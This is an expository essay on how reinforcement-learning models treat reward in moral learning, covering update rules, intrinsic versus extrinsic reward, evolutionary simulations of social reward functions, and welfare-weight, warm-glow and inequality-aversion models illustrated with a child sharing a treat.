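# Intrinsic reward signals in computational models of moral learning

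## Reward, value and the question of what moral learning starts from

Reinforcement learning is a family of mathematical models in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers use the models to train machines, and psychologists and neuroscientists use them to explain how animals and people learn. Over roughly the past fifteen years, researchers have also applied them to moral conduct, for instance to how people come to share what they have or to avoid hurting others. Every model needs a rule that specifies which outcomes are rewarding, and this rule is easy to write down for food or money but not for moral conduct. A person might share because sharing has paid off before, or because the other person's happiness is an intrinsic reward, meaning one that needs no further payoff. Computational models of moral learning differ over which social and moral outcomes,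 if any, are intrinsically rewarding.

### How a learner comes to value an action

In a reinforcement-learning model, the state is the situation the learner is in, and the action is what it does there. The reward is a number the learner receives after an outcome, and the reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. Value is the learner's estimate of the total reward to expect from a state or an action. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the learner's aim as maximizing the sum of future rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

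The learner corrects its forecasts by comparing them with what happens. The reward it received minus the reward it expected is the prediction error, and after each outcome the learner moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value of the action just taken, r is the reward, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan* (Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher, 2025) gives the same rule in the notation of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a separate value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair.

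Suppose a child can keep a treat, which is worth 3 to her and 0 to the child beside her, or share it, which is worth 2 to each of them. Her reward is only her own payoff, the learning rate α is 0.2, and both actions start with a value of 0. The first time she keeps the treat, the prediction error is 3 − 0 = 3, and the value of keeping rises by a fifth of that, to 0.6. The second time, the error is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and the value rises to 1.08. The steps get smaller as the value nears 3. The value of sharing rises towards 2 in the same way.

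| Times she has tried the action | Value of keeping | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 1.79 |

The child ends up keeping, provided she tries both actions now and then. If she happened to share first and from then on always took the action with the higher value, she would go on sharing forever, because 0.40 is more than 0 and she would never find out what keeping brings. Learning models therefore include some exploration, which leads her to switch to keeping. Even if the value of sharing had already settled at 2, five tries at keeping would be enough to raise its value above that. In the long run, the result depends on the reward function, which here gives 3 for keeping and 2 for sharing.

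Rewards often come late, so the equation has to count the value of the next state as well as any immediate reward. Suppose the child has to open a cupboard before she can get the treat. Opening it brings no reward, but it leads to a state that has value. The learner therefore replaces r with r + γV′, where V′ is the value of the next state and γ, the discount factor, reduces the weight of later rewards. If having the treat in hand is worth 1.08 to her and γ is 0.9, the value of opening the cupboard rises from 0 to 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 1.08), or about 0.19. Barto likens this to the conditioned reinforcer, long familiar from animal experiments, which is a once neutral stimulus that becomes rewarding because it has so often come just before a reward. Value can spread in this way to cupboards, coins and friendly faces, however far they are from the original reward.

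### Learning with and without a model

The child in the table stores one number for each action, summing up her past rewards from it, and doesn't need to know what keeping leads to. This is model-free learning, and the stored number is a cached value. A model-based learner instead learns which actions lead to which outcomes, then chooses by what those outcomes are worth now. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) divides the knowledge behind such a choice into a transition function and a reward function. The transition function holds beliefs about what leads to what, for example that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function attaches a number to each outcome, say 10 to the chocolate and 0 to the fridge. The expected value of opening the fridge is then 0.9 × 10 = 9.

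Model-based and model-free learning respond differently when the world changes. Suppose the child has kept two treats, so the value of keeping is 1.08, and has now eaten so many sweets that another is worth nothing to her. If she is a model-based learner and knows this, the value of keeping drops to 0 before she keeps another treat. If she is model-free, the value falls only after she keeps another treat and gets no reward from it, and then only to 0.86.

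Animals seem to do some of this looking ahead. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, reviews recordings from rats in mazes. As a rat nears an important junction, activity in its neural map of the maze runs briefly forward down the alternative paths. While the rat rests, the map can even produce short cuts that the rat has never taken. Planning takes a lot of computation, though, and people's reliance on it varies with age. Lockwood and colleagues cite studies in which the balance shifts from model-free towards model-based learning in adulthood and back again in old age.

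Several researchers have applied the distinction between model-free and model-based learning to morality. Cushman (2013) used it to separate valuing an action in itself ("lying is wrong") from valuing its expected consequences. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, built a similar framework for helpful behaviour in general. Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and Crockett (2020) applied it to learning how not to hurt people. They reasoned that adults who learned in childhood that harming others is wrong must still find out which actions cause harm in each new setting. In all of this work, the model-free learner receives rewards and the model-based learner looks them up in its model, but neither kind of learning determines what the rewards should be.

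### What makes learning moral

Lockwood and colleagues, in their review of the lifespan, define morality as the norms and values by which a social group guides its actions in terms of good and bad. On that definition, moral learning means learning the group's norms and values and how to act on them. The definition is convenient for experiments because a researcher can establish a group's norms without judging them. It also means that a child who absorbs a cruel local custom has learned morality as successfully as anyone else.

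The philosopher Railton argues that an account of moral learning needs a standard of getting things right, because learning is a "success term", since nobody learns that the earth is flat. To avoid having to decide which moral theory is true, he uses criteria that rival theories share. Moral thinking is meant to be impartial, general, consistent, and independent of appeals to special authority, and it guides what people think and do. Scientific inquiry has these features too, but morality also involves a non-instrumental concern with the harm or benefit to everyone an action may affect. Utilitarians think only harm and benefit matter, while those who believe in strict duties or put good character first think other things matter too, but no major tradition leaves harm and benefit out. Moral learning is then the process by which people come to think and act in ways that have all these features.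 Railton holds that people do this with the same general-purpose learning they use for objects and places, without an inborn moral faculty, and that they can reach moral ideas their community does not yet have.

The important word for the study of reward is "non-instrumental". If the child with the treat shares every time because her father gives her a sticker for it, she behaves well, but the other child's benefit plays no part in what she learns from. A good model of other people's interests would not be enough either, since a swindler also needs one. Railton recognises this difficulty in his own evidence. By 16 months, infants attend more closely to adults who call things by the wrong names, but this could be self-interest, because it is useful to know whom to trust. He gives more weight to experiments with puppets that have no dealings with the infant. From 4 to 6 months on, infants favour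 a puppet that helps another up a hill over one that gets in its way, and by 8 months they prefer a puppet that hinders the hinderer. These preferences look less like calculation, but an infant could like a helper without finding the helped puppet's success rewarding. Railton acknowledges that the mechanisms behind this early interest are unknown.

### What the equation leaves open

The update rule V ← V + α(r − V) does not restrict what r may stand for. Barto says that the standard theory takes the reward signal as given, and that a well-posed problem needs only a bounded function from states to numbers. He regards this abstraction as a strength because it lets the same mathematics apply to a great many problems. A theory of moral learning, however, has to specify what the reward is, and most of what is distinctive about the theory will lie in how it does so. If the child's reward counted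 the other child's share as fully as her own, keeping would bring a reward of 3 and sharing a reward of 4, and the same equation with the same learning rate would teach her to share.

Theories of decision-making have mostly assumed that evolution fixed the reward function. Rigoli asks whether it also contains rewards that people acquire, and complains that researchers have rarely examined this explicitly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) argue in *Value Internalization* that learning must play a large part, because cultures and individuals differ so much in what they find rewarding, including how much weight they give to family members relative to strangers.

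Reward is easily confused with pleasure and motivation. Reward is the number the learner learns from. Pleasure is a feeling, and Barto notes that the standard theory doesn't address it at all. Research on "wanting" and "liking" suggests that being drawn to an outcome and enjoying it can occur separately. Motivation is whatever activates behaviour and gives it strength and direction, and it can change without any new learning. In an experiment Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When tested on a full stomach, they ran more slowly at once, before they could discover that the food was now less rewarding.

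Psychologists once had a similar dispute over curiosity. In Clark Hull's drive theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, all behaviour stemmed from a few bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through conditioned reinforcers. Then Harry Harlow and his colleagues found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food or water as a reward. According to Barto, two considerations persuaded most psychologists that the monkeys were not doing this because they had learned to associate the puzzles with food. Children explore so soon after birth that exploration has had little time to become associated with feeding. Exploration also stays appealing indefinitely, whereas a conditioned reinforcer loses its power unless it continues to be paired with the original reward.

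Anyone who proposes a moral reward takes on the same burden of proof, and may be tempted to posit a new reward for each behaviour. Harlow's group explained the monkeys' puzzle-solving by a "manipulation drive", and other researchers added drives for exploration and activity. Robert White objected in 1959 that continuing to add drives in this way would make the concept of a drive unrecognisable. A "sharing reward" that a modeller adds because children share would be no better unless it also predicted something else, such as what a child will do when sharing stops helping anyone.

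### Two senses of "intrinsic reward"

The phrase "intrinsic motivation" goes back to Harlow's experiments with monkeys, and its meaning in psychology has stayed roughly the same. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan quote the usual definition, by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci: doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Applied to outcomes instead of activities, this definition makes a reward intrinsic if the outcome is rewarding for its own sake. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic from instrumental value in much the same way.

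In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is more often one that the agent generates for itself, rather than an external reward that comes from the task. According to the review *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an external reward depends on the state, the action and the state that follows, while an intrinsic reward can also depend on the agent's internal representations and its model of the world. A typical example is a bonus for surprise, which shrinks as the agent learns even though the task has not changed. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common practice of training the agent on a weighted sum of the two kinds of reward.

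*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) contains a case that comes close to morality. Each agent's reward is β times its actual payoff in a game plus (1 − β) times the payoff it imagines getting against a copy of itself. For example, two children each have a treat that they can keep or share. If both keep, each gets 3. If both share, each gets 2 from her own treat and 2 from the other's, for a total of 4. If the other child keeps, keeping brings a reward of 3 whatever β is, while sharing brings 2β + 4(1 − β), which is more than 3 when β is below one half. The imagined payoff can therefore produce sharing. It is an intrinsic reward in the machine-learning sense because the agent generates it itself, but it does not take the other child's welfare into account.

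Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against equating "intrinsic" with "internal". They describe a child who does his homework carefully because he believes it will get him the job of his dreams. His motive is internal, but he isn't doing the homework for its own sake. He might even award himself a mental point for every page. Those points would come from him rather than his school, but they would mean nothing to him if the job ceased to exist. Conversely, something can be valued for its own sake even when an engineer would class its reward as extrinsic. A program that collects food in a simulated world gets its points from the task, so an engineer calls them extrinsic, but a child who likes the taste of chocolate wants nothing further from it. The liking doesn't have to serve a bodily need either. Barto notes that animals eat with enthusiasm foods that meet no such need.

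The machine-learning sense of "intrinsic" does little to distinguish between rewards in people. Barto argues that every reward signal arises inside the organism, in the brain's reward system, even when a pat on the head or a word of praise sets it off. If "intrinsic" meant "from within", the effect of money would be intrinsic too. Barto concludes that rewards lie on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic, with no clean division. In *On what motivates us*, Morris, Grehl and colleagues (2022) likewise call intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour computationally similar, since both aim at more reward and less punishment. This similarity holds for the learning rule, so the rule cannot show whether an outcome is rewarding for its own sake. That depends on how much of the reward would remain if the outcome led to nothing else.

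Oudeyer and Kaplan, following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, use "intrinsic" more narrowly, for interest that comes from comparing pieces of information, as novelty and surprise do, regardless of what the information means. This excludes the search for food and also any pleasure in a friend's recovery, which depends entirely on what the news means. The definition suits robots that explore, but it would rule out every moral reward by stipulation.

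### The candidate rewards

In the example of the treat, sharing earns the child exactly 1 less reward than keeping. Anything that adds more than 1 to the reward for sharing will lead her to share, and researchers have proposed several rewards that might do so. One is vicarious reward, which the learner receives when something good happens to another person. Its size depends on a welfare weight, which multiplies the other person's gain or loss before it enters the learner's own reward. Another is conformity reward. The children around her share, and she finds it rewarding to match them, apart from any benefit that matching brings. Complying with a norm could also be rewarding. This differs slightly from conformity, because a child can follow the rule that treats are for sharing even when everybody else in the room breaks it. Approval reward comes from being thought well of, or from imagining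 it.

She might also share without any moral reward. If the other child will give her 2 back tomorrow, and γ is 0.9, sharing is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 to her, so she would share even with the most selfish reward function. An observer who sees only that she shares cannot tell which explanation is right. Their predictions start to differ when the circumstances change, such as when the adult leaves the room, the other children start keeping their treats, the child beside her turns out to dislike sweets, or she learns that she will never meet that child again.

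## How evolution could make social outcomes rewarding

Learning can make new things rewarding, as when a coin becomes rewarding because it buys food, but it needs some rewards to start from. In animals, natural selection supplied them. Food is easy to explain because an animal that finds eating rewarding will probably live longer and leave more offspring. Vicarious reward is harder to explain because a child who finds another child's enjoyment rewarding will sometimes give away her own treat. Researchers have studied this puzzle with simulated learners that inherit their reward functions, so that selection can act on those functions.

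### The search for a good reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, divide adaptation into two processes. Over many generations, evolution shapes the reward function that an individual inherits. The individual then spends its life learning from that function. Singh and colleagues judge a reward function by the fitness of its learners, where fitness stands for success in reproducing. The best reward function, r*, is the one whose learners have the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

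r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one learner's life, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and E is an average over possible environments and chance events. argmax_r picks the reward function r that makes this average largest. To evaluate a candidate reward function, the researchers give it to a simulated learner, put the learner in a randomly chosen environment, let it learn for a lifetime and add up its fitness. They repeat this many times and take the average.

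Singh and colleagues found reward functions that led to higher fitness than rewarding the learner only when its fitness increased. These functions rewarded something with no fitness value of its own. This is surprising because a reward for fitness alone matches exactly what selection favors.

In their hungry-thirsty simulation, the learner lives on a grid of 36 squares, which walls divide into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. Their positions differ between environments but stay fixed for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating removes hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty learner cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger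 and thirst. The best one was this:

| State of the learner | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. In those rows, its reward is 0.04 lower per step when it is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. With much larger penalties, learners kept their thirst down but ate too little.

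A learner with unlimited time would not need a penalty for thirst. It would eventually discover that drinking makes eating possible, and would come to value the steps that lead to water because they also lead to food. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile from the beginning, so the learner spends less of its life discovering that it should drink.

Planning doesn't remove the problem if the planner has a poor model of the world. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a model-based bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can't see a worm until it reaches it. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird's model ignores where the bird has just been, so it keeps predicting worms where the bird ate before. When only eating brought a reward, the bird usually got stuck, and it ate about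 1 worm in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function put a small weight on eating and a much larger one on doing things the bird had not done recently. With that reward function, the bird ate about 409 worms.

Singh and colleagues found these reward functions by trying out candidates. The candidates did not have to arise by mutation or spread through a population, so the results show which reward functions selection would favour, but not whether evolution would produce them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates natural selection more closely. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and reproduces or dies depending on its own age and energy, and no central procedure selects which agents reproduce. However, the rewards in that simulation concern food and movement, not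 other agents.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues use the framework to redefine intrinsic reward. They call a reward intrinsic when the rewarded event is only distantly connected to fitness, so the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is one of degree. Sex bears on fitness more directly than childhood play does, although even sex only predicts reproductive success. Like Barto, who is one of them, they do not define intrinsic reward by where the signal arises, since all reward signals arise inside the organism. They also deny that intrinsic rewards are conditioned reinforcers, citing the same evidence as Barto that exploration appears very early and keeps its appeal. They conclude that evolution built these rewards in, as it did the reward for food. In one of their simulations, boxes contain food only in the second half of the learner's life,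 and the best reward function makes opening boxes relatively rewarding from the start. The learner therefore opens empty boxes in the first half and is ready to get the food when it appears.

This scale does not measure whether an individual values something for its own sake. A mother's delight in feeding her baby bears on her fitness about as directly as anything could, which puts it near the extrinsic end, yet she may want nothing beyond feeding the baby. Why selection favoured a reward is a separate question from whether the outcome would still be rewarding if it led to nothing else. The thirst penalty raises fitness only because drinking makes eating possible, but a learner with that penalty would keep drinking even if thirst no longer prevented it from eating. Similarly, vicarious reward could have spread because it benefited the people who had it, yet depend only on the other person's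 welfare.

### Does cooperating become rewarding in itself?

The effect of sharing on a learner's fitness depends on whether her partner also shares, and so on the partner's reward function, whereas drinking water benefits her regardless of what other learners find rewarding. No social reward is therefore best for every mix of partners, so researchers study whether a reward function can spread when it is rare and persist against alternatives once it is common.

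Dridi and Akçay (2017), in *Learning to Cooperate*, asked how evolution could make social outcomes rewarding in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two partners choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. A partner who cooperates loses c and gives the other b, while defecting changes neither partner's payoff. For example, suppose two children each have a treat they could share, with c = 1 and b = 2. If only one shares, she loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both share, each ends up 1 better off than if neither had.

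These material payoffs determine how many offspring an individual has, but it learns from four inherited numbers that serve as its rewards, one for each outcome of the game. After each round, it multiplies the reward by a learning rate that shrinks over time and adds the result to the value of the action it just took. The rule does not subtract the expected reward, so a positive reward always strengthens an action and a negative one always weakens it. A pair can therefore settle permanently into an outcome, such as mutual cooperation, only if both partners find it rewarding.

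Dridi and Akçay first let four inherited patterns compete.

| Pattern | Outcomes it makes rewarding | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Both cooperate, or only the partner does | Can be stable |
| Other-regard | Both cooperate, or only the learner does | Every other pattern can invade it |
| Selfish | Neither cooperates, or only the partner does | Realistic can always invade it |
| Manipulator | Same as Realistic, but mutual defection is punishing | Can be stable |

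Other-regard fails because children with this reward cannot learn to stop sharing. In a population of such children, everyone shares and comes out 1 ahead. A single Selfish child learns to keep her treat and accept theirs, comes out 2 ahead, and so leaves more offspring. Realistic children do better against her because they are punished when they share and she doesn't, so they soon stop. They sometimes settle into sharing with one another, so they can invade a Selfish population. Other-regard survived only in mixed populations that also contained Realistic learners, and only if those learners cooperated more often with Other-regard partners than with each other.

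When Dridi and Akçay let all four numbers evolve freely, with partners meeting for 150 rounds, the successful patterns were mostly ones that rewarded mutual cooperation and punished cooperating alone. Cooperation became more frequent as the ratio of benefit to cost rose, but the population still spent about 15 to 20 per cent of the time in the Selfish pattern at every ratio. With only 10 rounds, Selfish was the most common pattern at every ratio, because conditional cooperators had too little time to learn to defect against it.

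Mutual cooperation gives each partner a payoff of b − c, so a learner that finds it rewarding may just be responding to its own payoff. Dridi and Akçay reply that the evolved rewards do not track payoffs accurately. On average, the most rewarding outcome was mutual defection, which has a payoff of zero. This shows that selection can separate reward from payoff, but it is not evidence that selection produces concern for the partner.

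A second set of simulations tests for such concern more directly. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with the learning rate, the reward is

r = x + w·y + m(x + s)(y + s) + d|x − y|

where x is the learner's payoff and y is the partner's. The number w is a welfare weight. A positive m makes the partner's gain count for more when the learner is also doing well, while s is a constant that keeps the brackets positive. The last term rewards or punishes inequality, depending on the sign of d. The weights w, m and d could each evolve to any value between −1 and 1.

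The average welfare weight w stayed negative at every ratio of benefit to cost, though it moved closer to zero as the ratio rose. A learner with a negative w finds its partner's gain unrewarding in itself. The multiplicative weight m stayed near zero until the ratio passed a threshold, then jumped to about 0.5. In the treat game, with the constants Dridi and Akçay used, the multiplicative term makes an extra unit for the partner count twice as much when both children share as when only the learner does. So concern for others evolved, but in a form that depends on the learner's own success. It did not lead to more mutual cooperation. Mutual defection became less common, but more pairs had one partner who cooperated and another who took advantage.

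### Rewards for theft and retaliation

An inherited social reward need not motivate kindness. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) studied a game between a thief and a victim who can retaliate in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*. Learning from payoffs lets both players adjust to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also systematically lead them to make choices that are bad for them.

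Suppose each theft moves 2 units from the victim to the thief, and retaliation takes 1 more unit from the victim and 3 from the thief. A victim who learns only from her payoffs finds that she loses 1 unit each time she retaliates. If she gives up before the thief has learned to fear her, he will keep stealing. An inherited reward of 2 for retaliating would turn her loss of 1 into a net reward of 1, so she would continue. The thief would then lose a net 1 unit on each theft and eventually stop.

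The thief could also inherit a reward of 2 for stealing, which would keep his net reward positive even when the victim retaliates. She would then lose 3 units each time, instead of the 2 she would lose by giving up. Whether a rigid reward helps her therefore depends on whether her opponent can still learn.

Morris and colleagues combined evolutionary analysis, reinforcement-learning simulations and a behavioural experiment, and concluded that the balance between flexibility and rigidity depends on the game's learning dynamics. Predicting which rewards would evolve therefore requires knowing how the players learn as well as the payoffs. The example also shows that a reward can evolve because of its effect on what someone else learns. The victim's reward for retaliating improves her fitness only if the thief changes his behaviour.

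### Evolving rewards for other players' success

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used larger groups and more complex games. Five players at a time move around a simulated landscape and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a reservoir, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow only where others remain nearby, so a group that picks as fast as it can soon destroys its supply. In both games, players can also fine one another, which takes 1 from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the player who receives it.

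Each player learns from its own apples and fines plus an additional reward, which a small neural network calculates from the recent earnings of all five players. Evolution sets the network's weights, so it could make other players' success rewarding, punishing or irrelevant, and could treat the learner's own earnings differently from the other players'. Without the additional reward, groups earned a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

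When Wang and colleagues gave every player its own evolving reward network and matched players at random, groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because the networks tended to evolve to reward selfish behavior. They then grouped players by how cooperative each had recently been, so that players who cleaned a lot met others who did the same. This grouping sharply raised scores for players with reward networks, but it did not improve scores for players that learned only from their own earnings.

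A third arrangement succeeded with random matching. All five players in a game used the same reward network, and the network's fitness was the group's total earnings. Each player's decision-making network was still selected on that player's own earnings. These groups did as well as groups with a hand-designed aversion to inequality. In Cleanup, the evolved reward network mostly made other players' earnings rewarding, which is close to a positive welfare weight. In Harvest, it was more complex, perhaps because it also had to keep players from picking too much.

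The additional reward helps in the same way as the thirst penalty. A player that clears waste has to wait for any benefit, and others may eat most of the apples, so it learns little about the value of cleaning from its own rewards. If it is also rewarded when others eat apples, it gets a useful signal much sooner.

The shared network also removes the main danger to an unselfish reward function, because no player in the group can have a more selfish one. Genetic inheritance does not normally ensure this. Wang and colleagues suggest that in humans the shared network might represent a cultural norm, which can spread according to how well groups do under it. If so, the simulation supports cultural evolution more than biological inheritance. The simulation also gives players perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, whereas people must infer them from smiles, frowns and other signals that can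 mislead.

### When other-regarding rewards fail to evolve

When children are matched at random, a reward that makes them share with everyone always does worse than one that makes them keep their treats, however much good sharing does overall. Let p be the probability that a child who always shares meets another sharer, and q the probability that a child who always keeps her treat meets a sharer. Relative to mutual keeping, the sharer gains 2p − 1 on average and the keeper gains 2q, so sharing does better only if p − q is greater than one half. Random matching makes p equal to q, so this condition is never met.

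A reward for helping can therefore spread if helpers tend to meet helpers, as in the second arrangement that Wang and colleagues tried, or if relatives interact. It can also spread if individuals can tell what others find rewarding. Dridi and Akçay cite earlier mathematical work in which other-regarding preferences can be stable if players can observe each other's preferences before they act. Otherwise selection leads to preferences that match fitness. Repeated interaction is a partial substitute, because players can gradually learn from a partner's behaviour what the partner finds rewarding. But the interaction has to last long enough for them to learn this, and the benefits of helping have to be large compared with what the helper loses. Even then, the reward that evolves may be for mutual cooperation and not for the partner's welfare.

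### From "selection would favour it" to "people have it"

Even if a simulation shows that a social reward would spread, people have inherited it only if their ancestors lived in conditions like the simulated ones, the reward arose in the first place, and nothing else served the same function. The first requirement is a serious weakness because Dridi and Akçay's results depend on the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of rounds, which are both hard to estimate for early human groups.

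The researcher also decides in advance what can evolve. The networks that Wang and colleagues used received only information about earnings, so they could produce a reward for other players' success but not for approval or for obeying a rule. The results show that a reward for others' success can sustain cooperation, but not whether evolution would have favored it over the other two.

Selection acts on what individuals do, so it cannot favour one reward function over another if both always lead to the same behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, learners that found mutual defection rewarding settled into the same outcomes as Realistic learners, for whom it was neutral. So even if selection favoured cooperative behaviour, that doesn't establish which reward produced it. Selection might even have favoured something much more general. In the simulations of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner,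 learners start out responsive to a caregiver's praise and acquire more specific rewards from it. This would explain differences between cultures more easily than an inherited welfare weight does.

The evidence from people and animals is mixed. Dridi and Akçay note that their model fits experiments in which some people cooperate if others do and some don't cooperate at all, and brain studies in which cooperation appears to be rewarding. But they also cite researchers who think that participants in such experiments often misunderstand the game at first and then learn from their own payoffs. In some studies, primates and rats chose an option that also fed a partner, while in others animals seemed to pursue only their own gain.

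Experiments could distinguish the possibilities more clearly by removing the exchange. If people inherited mainly a reward for mutual cooperation, they should find another person's gain rewarding when the two are working together, and much less so when a stranger who can do nothing for them wins money. Someone who places a positive, unconditional weight on others' welfare should find the stranger's win rewarding too.

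## Reward from other people's well-being

A stranger's good luck can be rewarding only if the learner's reward function includes what happens to other people. The simplest way to include it is to multiply the other person's payoff by a welfare weight and add it to the learner's own:

r = r_self + w·r_other

Here r_self and r_other are the two people's payoffs, and w is the welfare weight. If the child keeps the treat, her reward is 3 whatever w is, because the boy beside her gets nothing. If she shares it, they each get a payoff of 2 and her reward is 2 + 2w, so she will learn to share if w exceeds 0.5.

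That threshold depends on how much she has to give up in order to share. If she could give the boy his 2 by losing only 0.2 of her own 3, a weight above 0.1 would be enough. A single generous act therefore shows only that w is above some minimum. To measure w, researchers have to vary how much the giver loses by sharing.

The weight also depends on who the other person is. People tend to value others' gains less as social distance grows, which psychologists call social discounting and often describe with the formula w = 1/(1 + kN). N is the other person's rank in closeness to the learner, with 1 the closest, and k sets how steeply concern falls. The child would share her treat with the 19 people closest to her if k = 0.05, and with the closest nine if k = 0.1. Psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a readiness to hurt others for gain, may partly consist of placing low weights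 on others' well-being. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* reports that concern falls more steeply in people with more of these traits.

### What the other person's term could measure

So far, r_other has meant the other person's actual gain. It could also mean the feeling that the learner perceives or infers in that person. Lockwood (2016), in *The anatomy of empathy*, distinguishes two reactions to this feeling. In affective empathy, the observer shares the other person's state while knowing that it is the other person's. In empathic concern, the observer feels for the other person and wants to relieve their suffering, but need not share their state. A child who winces when another child cries may therefore want the crying to stop or want the other child to be well, and these wishes can lead to different actions.

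The economist James Andreoni proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from giving. In a learning model, this adds a fixed bonus g whenever the learner gives something, regardless of how the gift affects the recipient. The child shares if g is more than 1. She gets no bonus if somebody else gives the boy a treat, whereas a child with a high welfare weight would find that just as rewarding as giving it herself.

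Equality is another candidate. In the model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, with x for the learner's payoff and y for the other person's, the reward is

r = x − D·max(y − x, 0) − A·max(x − y, 0)

D is the penalty per unit for being behind, A is the penalty per unit for being ahead, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that D is at least as large as A. Keeping the treat puts the child 3 ahead, so her reward is 3 − 3A. Sharing leaves the two equal and brings her 2, so she shares if A is more than one third. When she divides a sum of money, each coin she gives away reduces her share by 1 and the gap by 2, so the formula predicts that she will give half if A is above one half and nothing if it is below. In experiments, many people give an amount in between. The penalties need not be innate, since *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*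 reports that people can pick up another person's attitude to inequality.

Finally, the learner might care only about not doing harm. Her reward is then her own payoff minus h times any loss she causes. This reward doesn't make the child share, however large h is, because the boy started with nothing and is no worse off if she keeps the treat. She would share only if she thought part of the treat was already his. Any reward for avoiding harm needs a baseline for measuring loss, which this formula doesn't specify.

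The five versions usually match, so it takes a slightly odd case to tell them apart. Suppose the boy has a stomach ache. Chocolate would delight him now but make him feel much worse in the afternoon. By tomorrow he will be well enough to enjoy it.

| What the child does | Her payoff | His gain in the end | Joy she sees | Version that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives him a chocolate now | 2 | −2 | 3 | His perceived feeling |
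| Hides a chocolate in his bag for tomorrow | 2 | 4 | 0 | His actual gain |
| Hides a toffee in his bag for tomorrow | 2 | 2 | 0 | Equality |
| Hands him a liquorice he won't eat | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | Warm glow |
| Keeps everything | 3 | 0 | 0 | Avoiding harm |

The last column assumes a weight of 1 on his gain, on the joy she sees or on harm, a bonus of 1 for any gift, and 0.5 for both A and D. The child who cares about equality gives the toffee rather than the chocolate, though she loses the same amount by giving either, because the chocolate would leave him better off than she is. The child with the warm glow gives the liquorice because she loses least by giving it. The child who only avoids harm acts as a selfish child would, and the two would act differently only if they could gain by hurting him. The child who responds to perceived feelings might also hide the chocolate if she could picture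 the boy finding it tomorrow and found that picture rewarding.

### Learning on someone else's behalf

In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016) tested whether other people's outcomes can train a learner's choices. Participants chose between symbols that paid out with different probabilities. Depending on the round, the payment went to the participant, another person or nobody. Participants learned which symbols were more likely to pay the other person, though more slowly than they learned for themselves. More empathic participants learned faster for the other person.

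Slower learning for others doesn't necessarily mean that people care less about them. Two different changes to the learning rule would produce it. After an outcome for somebody else, the learner might move her estimate a smaller fraction of the way (a lower learning rate α), or she might receive a smaller reward (a lower welfare weight w). Suppose a choice always brings the other person 1 unit:

| Learner | Value after 5 trials | Value after 20 trials |
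|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, w = 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| α = 0.1, w = 1 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| α = 0.2, w = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

After five trials, the learners with the low learning rate and the low welfare weight have similar values. After twenty, the value for the learner with the low learning rate has nearly reached that of the learner in the first row, while the value for the learner with the low welfare weight has levelled off near one half.

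The 2016 experiment shows that another person's reward can drive learning, but not how much weight participants give it relative to their own. Choosing well for the other person cost them no money, so a participant with a w of 0.01 would still do best to pick the symbol that paid the other person. When only the other person's money is at stake, halving w has the same effect on choices, under the usual choice rule, as doubling the randomness of those choices. Measuring w requires choices between the participant's own gain and the other person's.

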